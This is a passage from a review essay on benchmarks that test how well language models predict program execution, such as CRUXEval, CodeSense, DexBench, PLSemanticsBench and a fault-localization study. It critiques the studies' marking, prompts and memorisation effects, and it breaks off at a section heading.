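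A written trace is another good place to look for aliasing mistakes. At step 12 of the run of `f`, a correct trace must show the 10 in both `xs` and `ys`. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) examined the errors that Code World Model, the Meta model trained on execution traces, made when writing out full runs of the CRUXEval functions. The model got 85.0% of outputs right. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers, while lists made up only 9% of the wrong answers.

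That is mildly encouraging about lists, but many functions build a new list instead of changing an existing one. In a separate test of nested function calls, the model got all ten list cases right, but Rahmani had deliberately chosen functions without side effects. Changing a list while looping over it was one of the patterns that made the model's traces exceed their length limit. GPT-4 had also made a mistake on this pattern in the CRUXEval example from January 2024.

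Other sources touch on shared data but don't measure how well models predict its effects. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) includes two well-known Python traps in its list of bug types: a default argument that keeps its contents from one call to the next, and a grid whose rows are all the same list. It tests debugging, though, and a model could fix a well-known trap because it recognises the text. *RepoAudit* (2025), which describes a code-auditing system, gives one example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly named the two things a pointer might refer to. None of these studies tests whether models can tell if a function is pure.

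### Questions about real code

In *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the broadest set of questions about what happens inside a function. They collected 544 Python, 100 C and 100 Java projects, ran tests on them, and recorded the values at each statement. They made 4,483 questions from these records and put them to 14 models. Three were commercial (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and the rest were small open models.

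| What the model must predict | Languages | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the first one, two or three statements of a function | Python, C | 2,591 | No model above 50% on one statement in Python; Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 20% on three |
| Result of a single statement, given the values just before it | Python, C | 1,030 | Best on comparisons and constants, worst on arithmetic and library calls |
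| Output of a whole function, or its input | Python, C, Java | 476 | About 12% at best on the inputs of small functions |
| Whether a branch runs | Python | 232 | Easier than loops |
| Number of loop passes, or values in and after a loop | Python | 105 | Passes easiest, values after the loop hardest |
| Whether two pointers are aliases | C | 49 | Easier than branches |

The aliasing questions come closest to testing side effects, but they don't test them directly. A pointer is a C variable that holds a memory address. In an example from slides on *CodeSense* for the 2026 ICLR conference, Roy, Chen and colleagues make `p` point to `x`, run `q = p`, change `x`, and ask whether `p` and `q` are aliases. The line `q = p` is enough to answer the question. The equivalent question about `f` is whether `xs` and `ys` are the same list, which is easier to answer than what `xs` contains after line 7.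 Roy and colleagues suspect that models match text like `p=q` to the definition of aliasing in the prompt.

Forty-nine yes-or-no questions is also a small sample. Random guessing would usually score between about 36% and 64%, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean much. The project still lists aliasing between Python or Java objects, which `f` involves, as future work.

A model could also answer some branch questions correctly without tracing the code. One question uses a function that converts dates and raises an error if the year is outside the range 1900 to 9999. The model must say whether the error line runs for 3 July 1907. It doesn't, and a model could get this right by assuming that error lines seldom run in a project's own tests.

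Single-statement questions leave less room for such guesses because they ask for a value. In the same function, `Yp = year + 4716` gives 6,623 when `year` is 1907. Models that can write whole programs do surprisingly badly on questions like this. The test is probably responsible for some of the difficulty, because many of the prompts told models to give only the answer, which kept them from writing out intermediate steps.

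Another experiment in *CodeSense* supports this suspicion. Roy and colleagues asked models for rough descriptions of values, such as whether a number was positive and above 10 or whether a list was empty, and supplied definitions of the categories. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 31.6% right with the definitions alone and 78.4% with three worked examples added. Three examples can't teach a model what Python's operators do, so most of the gain must have come from clarifying what kind of answer was expected.

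The score of about 12% for predicting inputs is a poor estimate of how well models reason backwards. Roy and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded value, but many inputs can lead to the same output. For example, `f` returns 4 for every list of three whole numbers, so a model that gave a different list of three would have been marked wrong despite finding a valid input. On CRUXEval's input questions, which accept any input that works, GPT-4 scored 75% with written reasoning in early 2024. The two benchmarks use different code, so the marking rule can't explain the whole gap.

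### Runs that end in an error

Some runs stop with an error, which Python calls an exception, instead of returning a value. If a caller passes `f` the tuple `(3, 4, 6)`, a Python sequence that can't change, the loop works normally and `total` reaches 10. Line 7 then raises an `AttributeError` because tuples have no `append`. The exception's type indicates what went wrong. Exceptions are useful in tests because some shortcuts give wrong answers for them. For example, "length plus one" still gives 4 for the tuple, even though `f` never returns a value.

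Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered the inputs of CRUXEval functions and kept more than 800 runs that raised an exception or, in 36 cases, looped endlessly. They started with the standard CRUXEval prompt, then tried adding instructions. One told the model to track the type of every variable as well as its value. Another told it to give the exception's type and message if the code raised one, and included an example of a list index out of range. The table shows how often each model named the right exception.

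| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.8% | 48.6% | 72.0% |
| With the instruction on types | 15.6% | 81.9% | 73.5% |
| With the instruction and example on exceptions | 80.6% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| With both | 81.3% | 98.9% | 89.9% |

Adding one instruction and one example to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score from 15% to 81%. The model must already have been able to work out most of these failures, so its original score was a poor measure of its understanding. The standard prompt doesn't mention exceptions and requires the model to complete an assertion with a literal value "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", without extra information. When the code raises an exception, no correct value exists, so a model that follows the prompt exactly has to invent one.

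Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 83% of the cases where the code looked up a missing dictionary key, but in only 5% of those where the code used a value of the wrong type. Whenever it predicted an exception, it was the right one. So the wording of the prompt affected some kinds of error far more than others, and comparing exception types under that prompt would be misleading about how well the model can predict each one.

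A model can do well on a test made up entirely of failing runs by predicting exceptions everywhere, so Spiess and colleagues also tried the prompt with both additions on inputs that run normally. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano hardly changed, but GPT-5.2's fell from 81.4% to 76.0%. It now wrongly predicted exceptions in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. It also reported some exception in 91% of the runs that really failed, so it still told the two kinds of run apart fairly well.

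Some models predict exceptions poorly even when the prompt mentions them. The prompts in *ThrowBench* (2025) list the possible exceptions as options, and six open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters had F1 scores between 19% and 38%. F1 combines the share of predicted exceptions that are right with the share of actual exceptions that the model finds.

A balance of failing and working programs matters in any test with so few possible answers. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), models judged whether programs had properties such as always terminating. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models rarely detected when a property failed but still did well when it held. A tendency to answer "OKAY" would produce this pattern without any analysis of the code. The chatbots that compared rewritten programs had the opposite tendency. In both cases, averaging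 over the two kinds of program would have hidden the difference in accuracy.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses questions designed to counter guessing. The model receives a program and a formal set of rules for the language, and must predict whether the program runs or which rule it breaks. Each valid program has invalid counterparts, so a model gains nothing by generally favoring one verdict. Some questions also change the rules, for example by making `+` mean subtraction. A model that relies on the usual meaning of `+` will answer these incorrectly, however well it handles standard Python.

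### Working back to an input

Programmers often have to reason from a result to its cause. A tester wants an input that reaches an untested line, and someone fixing a bug wants to know which input could have triggered it. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) built DexBench to test both this and ordinary prediction. It has 445 pairs of questions about Python programs of 10 to 78 lines. The programs come from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, and those from PythonSaga have more nesting and recursion.

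The forward question in each pair asks which lines run for a given input. The backward question names a branch that this input misses and asks the model to change the input so that the branch runs. For `f` and the input `[3, 5, 7]`, the forward answer is lines 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Line 6 doesn't run because the list contains no even number. Changing the 5 to a 4 answers the backward question, as do many other changes. A script checks the answer by running the program.

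Finding an input that produces a given behavior is harder to do from memory than predicting an output. A model may have seen a published test case's one fixed output next to the code in training, but that output doesn't help when the task is to find an input that makes the program behave differently. The model has to find the condition guarding the relevant branch, work out what state would satisfy it, and find an input that leads to that state. Memory can still help a little, because any input that reaches the branch is a correct answer, and the program's published tests may include one.

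The table gives scores for a single attempt at each question. "Both" is the percentage of pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly.

| Model | CRUXEval: forward | CRUXEval: backward | CRUXEval: both | PythonSaga: forward | PythonSaga: backward | PythonSaga: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |
| Grok-4 | 85.6 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 55.3 | 93.6 | 51.1 |
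| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 72.1 | 51.0 | 6.4 | 57.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the 13 models did better on the backward questions, and much of the difference comes from the marking. A forward answer must list exactly the right lines, while a backward answer only has to make the program reach one branch. Llama 3.2 3B never got a forward question right but reached the branch in 12.8% of the CRUXEval programs, which a model can sometimes do by changing the input more or less at random.

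The models also lost many marks over formatting. Hasanov and colleagues classified 88 of Grok-4's forward failures, and 79 came from listing lines that Python doesn't count as executable. GPT-4o lost marks in a similar way in CoCoNUT for listing function headers. On the backward questions, 72 of GPT-5 Mini's 77 classified failures were blank, incomplete or badly formatted answers. These failures weaken one of the benchmark's supporting results. GPT-5 Mini scored 77% on the HumanEval programs when it had to change an existing input and 93% when it could write a new one, which Hasanov and colleagues take to mean that changing an input requires more reasoning about causes. But the marking doesn't check whether the new input resembles the old one, so a model could ignore the original and do the same work in both versions.

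Hasanov and colleagues argue that success on both questions is a better sign of understanding than success on either alone. If a model used a single accurate picture of each program to answer both questions, its successes on the two should fall on the same programs. In the reported scores, they overlap little more than chance would predict. If Claude Sonnet 4's successes on the two questions were unrelated, it would get both right on 0.919 × 0.943, or 86.7%, of the CRUXEval programs, and it got both right on 87.6%. For the other models in the table, the two figures also agree to within about two and a half points. The joint score therefore adds little information to the separate scores. This doesn't show that the models lack such a picture, because formatting errors would weaken any link between the answers.

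One CRUXEval function splits a text into lines and stops if it meets an empty one. The original input, `'A(hiccup)A'`, is a single line, so the stopping branch never runs. Asked for an input that would reach that branch, Claude Sonnet 4 proposed `'A\n'`, where `\n` marks the end of a line, and explained that this would split into `'A'` and an empty line. Python's `splitlines` returns only `'A'`, so the branch still doesn't run. A second `\n` would have worked. A model that makes this mistake can still predict correctly what the function does with the original input, because that input has no line breaks.

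## Whether predictions survive changes to the code or its inputs

If a model keeps track of what a program does, its answers should stay the same after a meaning-preserving edit, which alters the program's text but not its behaviour, and should change when the program's output changes. For `f` and the input `[3, 4, 6]`, the answer should stay at 4 if someone rewrites the `for` loop as a `while` loop, and become 5 if the input gains another number. Testers need both kinds of change, because a model that has memorised "4" for this function will pass every test in which the correct answer stays the same.

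A score may drop after an edit simply because the edit made the program harder to follow. A `while` version of `f` needs a variable for the position in the list, so a reader has one more value to track on every pass. Chance also matters, because a model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong at random will miss some questions on a second attempt that it got right on the first, even without an edit.

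### Ten new inputs for each function

Spiess and colleagues, whose results on exceptions appear above, mainly wanted to know whether 14 models would score as well on CRUXEval after such changes. They altered each function's input slightly while keeping its type, and ran the function to get the correct output. They kept the 684 functions that ran normally on ten new inputs.

Separate tests edited the code and kept the inputs the same. One set of edits changed the code's structure by swapping operands or blocks, switching between `for` and `while` loops, or adding code that never runs. Another replaced the variable names with names common in 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked natural but were unrelated to the function.

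The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for seven of the models. The fourth column gives the share of functions for which the model predicted correctly on all ten new inputs, and the fifth gives the share expected if errors were independent.

| Model | Original items | New inputs | All ten right | All ten right, if errors were independent | Edited structure | New variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
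| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 94 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 71 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 10 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 1 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 | 1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.2 | 43.3 | 4.4 | under 0.1 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 16.8 | under 0.1 | 43.0 | 40.5 |

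The tests of edited code used a slightly different selection of functions, but the original scores on the two selections differ by less than two points.

New inputs made little difference to most models' scores. The 11 open models lost 1.1 points on average, and three improved, but GPT-5.2 lost 19.5 points. The new inputs can't have been much harder than the old ones, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano did equally well on both.

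Structural edits lowered accuracy more than new inputs did for several models. GPT-5 Nano lost 9 points and Nemotron 14B, an open reasoning model from NVIDIA, lost 11. New inputs had little effect on either model, so some of the structural edits probably just made the code harder to trace. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro made more errors on longer runs. Across all models and inputs, accuracy was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision (a loop check or a condition) and 33.7% on runs with more than 27.

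### Errors that cluster in particular functions

GPT-5.2 averaged 79.6% accuracy on the new inputs, but by a stricter measure of understanding, the share of functions with all ten inputs right, it scored 56.1%. If each prediction had independently had a 79.6% chance of being right, it would have got all ten right on only about 10% of the functions (0.796¹⁰). Its errors therefore cluster in certain functions. On the functions where it made at least one error, it averaged 5.4 out of ten.

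The strict score of 56% is far below 99%, and Spiess and colleagues treat it as a sign that GPT-5.2 is unreliable. But if its errors were random, GPT-5.2 would have got all ten inputs right for far fewer functions. For most of the functions, it had some method that worked on all ten. That method could be a correct account of the function or a shortcut as good as "length plus one" is for `f`. Some functions also give the same output for many inputs, which makes it easier to get all ten right.

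Two of the smaller models, Nemotron 7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B, had similar average scores on the new inputs (43.3% and 41.8%), but Qwen got all ten inputs right for 16.8% of the functions and Nemotron for only 4.4%. Qwen's failures were more concentrated in particular functions, while Nemotron's were spread more widely and looked more like slips.

### Why GPT-5.2's score fell

In a further experiment by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2's score on the original functions and inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2% with their modified prompt, which added instructions on types and exceptions. This makes it less convincing that small changes to the code or its inputs are what lower GPT-5.2's accuracy.

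| What GPT-5.2 received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original items, standard prompt | 99.1% |
| New inputs, standard prompt | 79.6% |
| Edited structure, standard prompt | 76.4% |
| New variable names, standard prompt | 75.8% |
| Original items, modified prompt | 76.2% |
| New inputs, modified prompt | 76.0% |

Five of the six scores lie between 75% and 80%. GPT-5.2 achieved the sixth, 99.1%, only when the function, input and prompt all matched the published benchmark. With the modified prompt, the gap between scores on original and new inputs shrank from 19.5 points to 0.2.

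Memorisation could explain this. OpenAI's model page *GPT-5.2* lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, more than a year and a half after CRUXEval's release, so the training data could easily have included the benchmark and its answers. Memorised answers would help only on the original items. However, the advantage disappeared when only the instructions and one worked example changed, which is harder to explain this way. A model's recall of a text can depend on what comes before it, but its recall of these answers would have to depend very closely on the standard prompt.

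With the modified prompt, scores fell by 23 points on the original items but only 3.6 on the new inputs. If the prompt had simply confused the model, the two drops should have been about the same. The new wording may have disrupted recall of the original items, or there may have been a fault in how that single run was carried out. Repeating the run would help to decide between these explanations, as would testing GPT-5.2 on new functions made with CRUXEval's own method.

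The models' default settings explain a different part of the results. Spiess and colleagues ran every commercial model with its defaults, which vary widely between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model's default reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI says prompting matters at this setting and recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps. The standard CRUXEval prompt instead forbids any extra information.

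Gemini 3 Pro's default thinking level is high, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. GPT-5's default is medium, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*, and GPT-5 Nano presumably has the same default. So GPT-5.2 probably answered directly while the two models that beat it on new inputs reasoned first.

Spiess and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, did better than the flagship. They suggest that compressing a model may make it less prone to overfitting. The difference in settings is a simpler explanation, but it can't explain the gap between GPT-5.2's scores on the original and new items, because the same setting applied to both.

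These results suggest that GPT-5.2 could predict about three quarters of such outputs without reasoning first, and that the 99% figure greatly overstated this ability. They are poor evidence that renaming a variable or changing an input stops the model from following a program. OpenAI has since replaced the model.

### Correct answers with faulty explanations

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) examined both whether models' answers survived edits to the code and how the models justified those answers. They gave nine models 479 programming contest solutions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and asked each model to predict an output and explain its prediction. Most of the models were told when an answer was wrong and could try again, up to five times within five minutes.

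Experts then labelled every explanation that accompanied a correct answer, without knowing which model had written it. They judged the reasoning faulty in 55% of these cases for Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), 50% for Mistral 7B, 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 3% for Qwen3-Coder, and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

One function joins the first letters of a list of words and checks whether the result equals a given string. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it compares "aa" with "a" and returns `False`. CodeGemma, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered `False` but explained that the acronym was "an apple". Because there are only two possible answers, a model will often be right even when its reasoning is wrong.

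The share of faulty explanations could be higher than Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report, because the experts may have been too generous. Two of the paper's examples of sound reasoning contain errors. In one, GraniteCode was asked the question discussed above and first answered `True`. After being told that this was wrong, it switched to `False`, the only option left, and incorrectly explained that the first letters of "an" and "apple" spell "an". In the other, Llama 3.2 listed six points on a line but concluded that there were seven, which happened to be the right answer.

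These explanations also give little evidence of how the models reached their answers, because the models often gave the answer first. When asked for the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4, GPT-5.2 answered 80. It then worked through the combinations, too late to affect that answer, and correctly found that multiplying all three gives −80. On its second attempt, it gave the right answer, 20.

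### Two studies that disagree about the same models

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested robustness by applying five meaning-preserving edits to the LiveCodeBench programs and to CRUXEval. In `f`, four of these edits would be renaming `total` to a random string such as `uoWIfiQc`, writing `0 == x % 2` in place of `x % 2 == 0`, turning the `for` loop into a `while` loop, and unrolling the loop, which means moving its last one or two passes into separate code after it. The fifth edit negates the condition of an `if` and swaps the `if` and `else` branches, but `f` has no `else`.

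Loop unrolling caused the largest drops. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 29.6% and GPT-5.2 from 97.1% to 29.0%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of what programs do.

There is good reason to doubt these figures. After unrolling, every model, from the small Llama 3.2 to Gemini 3, kept between 24% and 33% of its original score on LiveCodeBench and between 25% and 32% on CRUXEval. Models that differ so much in ability would be unlikely to lose such similar proportions if unrolling were confusing them.

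The pattern makes more sense if only about three in ten programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the rest were counted as failures. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report the share of all programs that each model got right, but not how many programs each edit applied to. If this explanation is correct, unrolling loops reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

Renaming applies to nearly every program, so it should avoid this problem. Eight of the nine models scored higher on both benchmarks after names were replaced with random strings. SemCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to describe how code runs, rose from 48.0% to 62.4% on LiveCodeBench. Random strings are unlikely to make code clearer. A possible explanation for the gains is that each program had up to two renamed versions and may have counted as correct if the model got either one right.

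The same problem affects another of the study's measures, the share of programs that a model got right only after an edit. This share was 36.5% for SemCoder. With five edits and up to two versions of each, the model had up to ten extra chances to get each program right.

An individual case can suggest the opposite. SemCoder correctly explained that a loop in one function would never run, then got the function wrong after `arr` was renamed `eAJMfVcq`. But a model that often makes mistakes will make some after any change, whether or not the change caused them.

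Only Gemini 3 did worse with new names. This finding directly conflicts with the results of Spiess and colleagues, as the CRUXEval scores show.

| Study and version of the code | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues, original | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Spiess and colleagues, new names | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, original | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, new names | 87.0% | 66.2% |

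Even on the original code, Gemini 3 scored 22 points lower in the second study than in the first, although it could try again after a wrong answer. In the second study it also got 100% of the LiveCodeBench programs right, so the simpler CRUXEval functions can't have been too hard for it. For 15.5% of the CRUXEval functions, Gemini failed on the original but succeeded on at least one edited version. Something other than the difficulty of the code must have caused many of its failures.

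The five-minute limit is one possible cause, since Gemini 3 Pro reasons at length by default, but this is a guess because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't give the reasoning settings they used. The choice of names is a less likely cause. Random strings may be harder to read than ordinary words, but it would be strange if they hurt only one of the two strongest models.

The request for an explanation probably matters most for GPT-5.2. The model does no reasoning by default, and it lost 23 points on renamed code when the prompt forbade extra text. It lost none when it could write an explanation and correct itself. The drop in the first study therefore can't reflect a general inability to follow code with meaningless names. Neither study supports a ranking of the two models.

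### Changing what the symbols mean

Researchers can also keep the program the same and change the rules of the language. In *PLSemanticsBench*, a benchmark of programs in a tiny C-like language, the prompt includes formal rules for how each kind of statement runs. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of altering these rules.

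The first test swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds, `<` means "greater than", and `==` means "not equal". If `n` starts at 0, running `n = (n + 1)` three times leaves it at −3 instead of the usual 3. The second test replaces the operators and keywords with symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, so the model has no habit to follow. Comparing the two separates the effect of habit from the general difficulty of applying unfamiliar rules.

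The table gives the percentage of programs for which a model predicted the final values of all variables, using rules written in small-step form. The short programs are human-written, with a median of 19 lines. The long ones are automatically generated, with a median of 794 lines.

| Model | Short: usual rules | Short: swapped meanings | Short: new symbols | Long: usual rules | Long: swapped meanings | Long: new symbols |
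|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 69 | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 15 | 0 | 1 |

On the short programs, QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, coped fairly well with symbols it had hardly ever seen but failed almost completely when familiar symbols changed meaning. Its problem was therefore the habit of reading familiar symbols in their usual way. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have this problem and made hardly any mistakes. On the long programs, both changes hurt every model by similar amounts, which suggests the main difficulty there was applying unusual rules hundreds of times.

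Misreading the rules probably didn't cause these failures, since most models could match nearly every rule to its English description in a preliminary multiple-choice test. Written reasoning didn't help Llama 3.3 70B overcome the habit of applying the usual meanings. It raised the model's score under the usual rules from 25% to 77%, but the score with swapped meanings fell from 5% to 2%.

How the rules are written also matters, and the effect differs between models. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote a second version of the rules in a notation called K, in which each rule covers more of the work. After the swap, QwQ got 71% of the short programs right with this version, up from 7% with the first, while OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 63% to 41%. QwQ could therefore override its habits, and a single score for "following the rules" would be misleading for either model.

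A drawback of the new symbols is that each takes several tokens, which roughly doubles the length of the long programs. The follow-up study *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* uses single-token symbols and requires only a short verdict. The open models in that study still did especially badly under both changes, so neither token length nor the need to write out a full result can fully explain the errors.

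A model that fails when operators are swapped may still understand ordinary programs. It could have an accurate internal account of how C works in which `+` always means addition. Experienced programmers would also make mistakes if `+` suddenly meant subtraction, and they would attribute those mistakes to knowing the usual meaning so well.

Success is more informative, because the training data almost certainly never included these programs with these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98% is therefore strong evidence that it worked out the answers. However, it could apply the rules one at a time in its written reasoning, and it was much less reliable at recording every step. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for the complete sequence of rules and states, Gemini got 32% of the short programs right with the usual meanings and 35% with the swapped meanings.

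### Taking lines away

If a model can predict a function's output when half the function is missing, a correct prediction on the full version is weak evidence that it followed every line. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used this idea to measure how far CRUXEval can be solved with shortcuts. They removed every possible combination of lines from the benchmark's functions, keeping the line that names the function and its arguments, and tested ten models on the resulting 71,994 incomplete functions.

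For a function C with a set of incomplete versions Inc(C), they define sensitivity as the average relative loss of accuracy:

Sens(C) = average over C′ in Inc(C) of [R(C) − R(C′)] / [R(C) + ε],

where R is the model's accuracy and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that the answer depends on having all the code. A score near 0 means that the model does about as well without it.

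With one line removed, the share of functions that still produced the original output when run in Python fell by 76 percentage points. With more than a fifth of the lines removed, it was close to zero. The models' accuracy at predicting outputs and inputs fell much more slowly. With half the lines removed, they had lost about 60% of their original accuracy on outputs and 44% on inputs.

Štorek and colleagues take this as evidence that models match patterns learned in training. Some of the surviving answers may be memorised, since the benchmark was already public. But if line 3 of `f` is missing, Python stops with an error at line 6 because `total` has no value, while a careful programmer could guess that `total` was meant to start at zero and still answer 4. Working out a missing line from the others takes some understanding of the code.

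The experiment therefore shows that a correct CRUXEval answer doesn't require every line of the code. This method can't determine whether a model ignores lines that are present.

Štorek and colleagues also designed a task called SemTrace, in which no line can be guessed from the others. Each function takes a number `x` and fills a list using four to ten lines such as `arr[2] = x - 65`. The order of the lines and the amounts added or subtracted are random. For `x = 81`, one function computes `x - 43`, `x + 88`, `x - 65` and `x - 74` to give `[38, 169, 16, 7]`. The chance of guessing even a four-element list is at most about one in 1.6 billion.

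When the function appeared alone in the prompt, GPT-4.1 got every list right, DeepSeek Coder V2 got 96% right and Llama 3.3 70B got 87%. These scores indicate that the three models were using the function's lines. Gemma 3 27B got only 12% right, which is still far above chance.

Štorek and colleagues placed the function among 20 to 80 unrelated ones, for a total of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Models predicted its output much less accurately when it was near the middle. At the worst positions, the median loss relative to each model's best score was 53% on CRUXEval and 93% on SemTrace. The strongest models could still copy a function word for word from anywhere in the text with more than 95% accuracy, so being able to find and repeat code evidently doesn't mean a model can work out what it does.

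Štorek and colleagues attribute the difference between 53% and 93% to shortcuts that protect a model's score on CRUXEval but don't work on SemTrace. The marking probably contributes too, because a SemTrace answer counts only if the whole list is right. If accuracy on each line fell from 98% to 70%, the share of perfect seven-line lists would drop from 87% to 8%, a relative loss of about 90%. The researchers' count of partly correct lists also points to a gradual decline.

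GPT-4.1 was the exception, with near-perfect SemTrace scores at every position. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorised sums of two-digit numbers, so they tested it with longer numbers. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 31 percentage points when the function was near the middle. With six-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 43% relative to its best score.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4.1 had been retrieving answers instead of processing the code. But a model that has memorized that 81 − 43 is 38 still has to read each line to know which number to subtract and where in the list to put the result. The results on longer sums show that GPT-4.1 has trouble doing harder arithmetic when the code is buried in a long text, and don't establish whether it loses track of the arithmetic or the code.

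## Finding the same bug after the code is rewritten

Fault localization is the task of identifying the line that causes a program's wrong behaviour, which requires comparing what the code does with what it is meant to do. Suppose someone changes line 6 of `f` to `total = total - x`. For `[3, 4, 6]` the function still returns 4, but the caller's list now ends in −10 instead of 10. A reader who knows that `f` should append the sum of the even numbers can find the fault by following `total`, or by noticing that a minus sign looks odd there. A reader who followed `total` should still be able to find the fault after someone renames the variables or adds an unused line.

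Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, applied this idea on a large scale, starting with 637 Python and 670 Java programs from public collections. Each program had a description of its purpose and at least 50 lines, with an average of about 250. The first version of the study put 600,010 tasks to nine models, and the 2026 revision put 750,013 to ten.

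A script planted one fault in each copy of a program. The fault was a loop that ran one step too few or too many, a `return` placed too early, a swapped Boolean operator (such as "and" for "or"), or a swapped arithmetic operator. The model received the description and the faulty program, and had to name the faulty line.

A model can fail this task because the description is too vague to reveal the fault. Haroon and colleagues therefore discarded every faulty program on which all the models failed. They call this majority voting, but they kept a program if even one model succeeded. They don't report running the programs to check that the planted fault changed the output, or that the rest of the program was correct.

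In the next phase, each model was tested only on programs whose fault it had already found, now edited in ways that didn't change what they did. The edits were misleading variable names, misleading comments, dead code (code that never runs or has no effect), and, in Java, reordered functions. Two further versions combined several edits. Each model wrote its own misleading names, comments and dead code, so the edits differed between models. The model then had to find the same fault with no record of its earlier answer. The models missed the fault in 78% of cases, and Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding of code is shallow.

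### The N-Queens example

The paper illustrates the method with a program that places N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. The program fills the board column by column. Before it places a queen, a helper called `is_safe` checks the row and the two diagonals to the left. The planted fault changes `n` to `n-1` in the loop over the lower diagonal, so the loop skips the bottom row. On a 4-by-4 board with rows numbered from 0, the faulty program accepts queens in rows 1, 3, 2 and 0 of successive columns, although the second and third attack each other.

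GPT-4o found this fault. Haroon and colleagues then renamed `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and `board` to `final_result`, and added the comment "This function checks how many queens are on the board." After these changes, GPT-4o identified a later line, `result.append(list())`, as the faulty one. The revised version of the paper uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same example.

However, the line the model flagged is wrong as printed. It should save the finished board, but `list()` makes an empty list, so the program would return a list of empty lists. The printed edited version also lacks the original's check on the upper diagonal. Haroon and colleagues may have shortened the code for publication. If the model received the code as printed, it flagged a real bug and the script marked its answer wrong.

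### Low scores before any edit

The models found few of the faults even in the unedited programs. The table gives the percentage found by three of the nine models in the first version of the study.

| Fault | Python: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Python: GPT-4o | Python: Llama 3.1 8B | Java: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Java: GPT-4o | Java: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped Boolean operator | 9.9 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 48.8 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
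| Early return | 83.3 | 74.6 | 17.3 | 70.8 | 36.4 | 6.9 |
| Loop off by one | 16.0 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| Swapped arithmetic operator | 85.8 | 68.2 | 37.1 | 73.3 | 15.4 | 11.5 |

On average, the models missed 74% of the faults that at least one of them had found. Some scores are so low that a success may have been a lucky guess among several suspicious lines.

The models again found 28.7% of the faults they had found before when the code was edited to have misleading names, 24.6% with misleading comments, 18.5% with dead code, and 15.8% with all three. Reordering the functions of Java programs cut accuracy by 83%. The large loss from every edit could mean that the models rely on all these surface features, or that many of the first successes were hard to repeat under any conditions.

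### What an unedited retest would show

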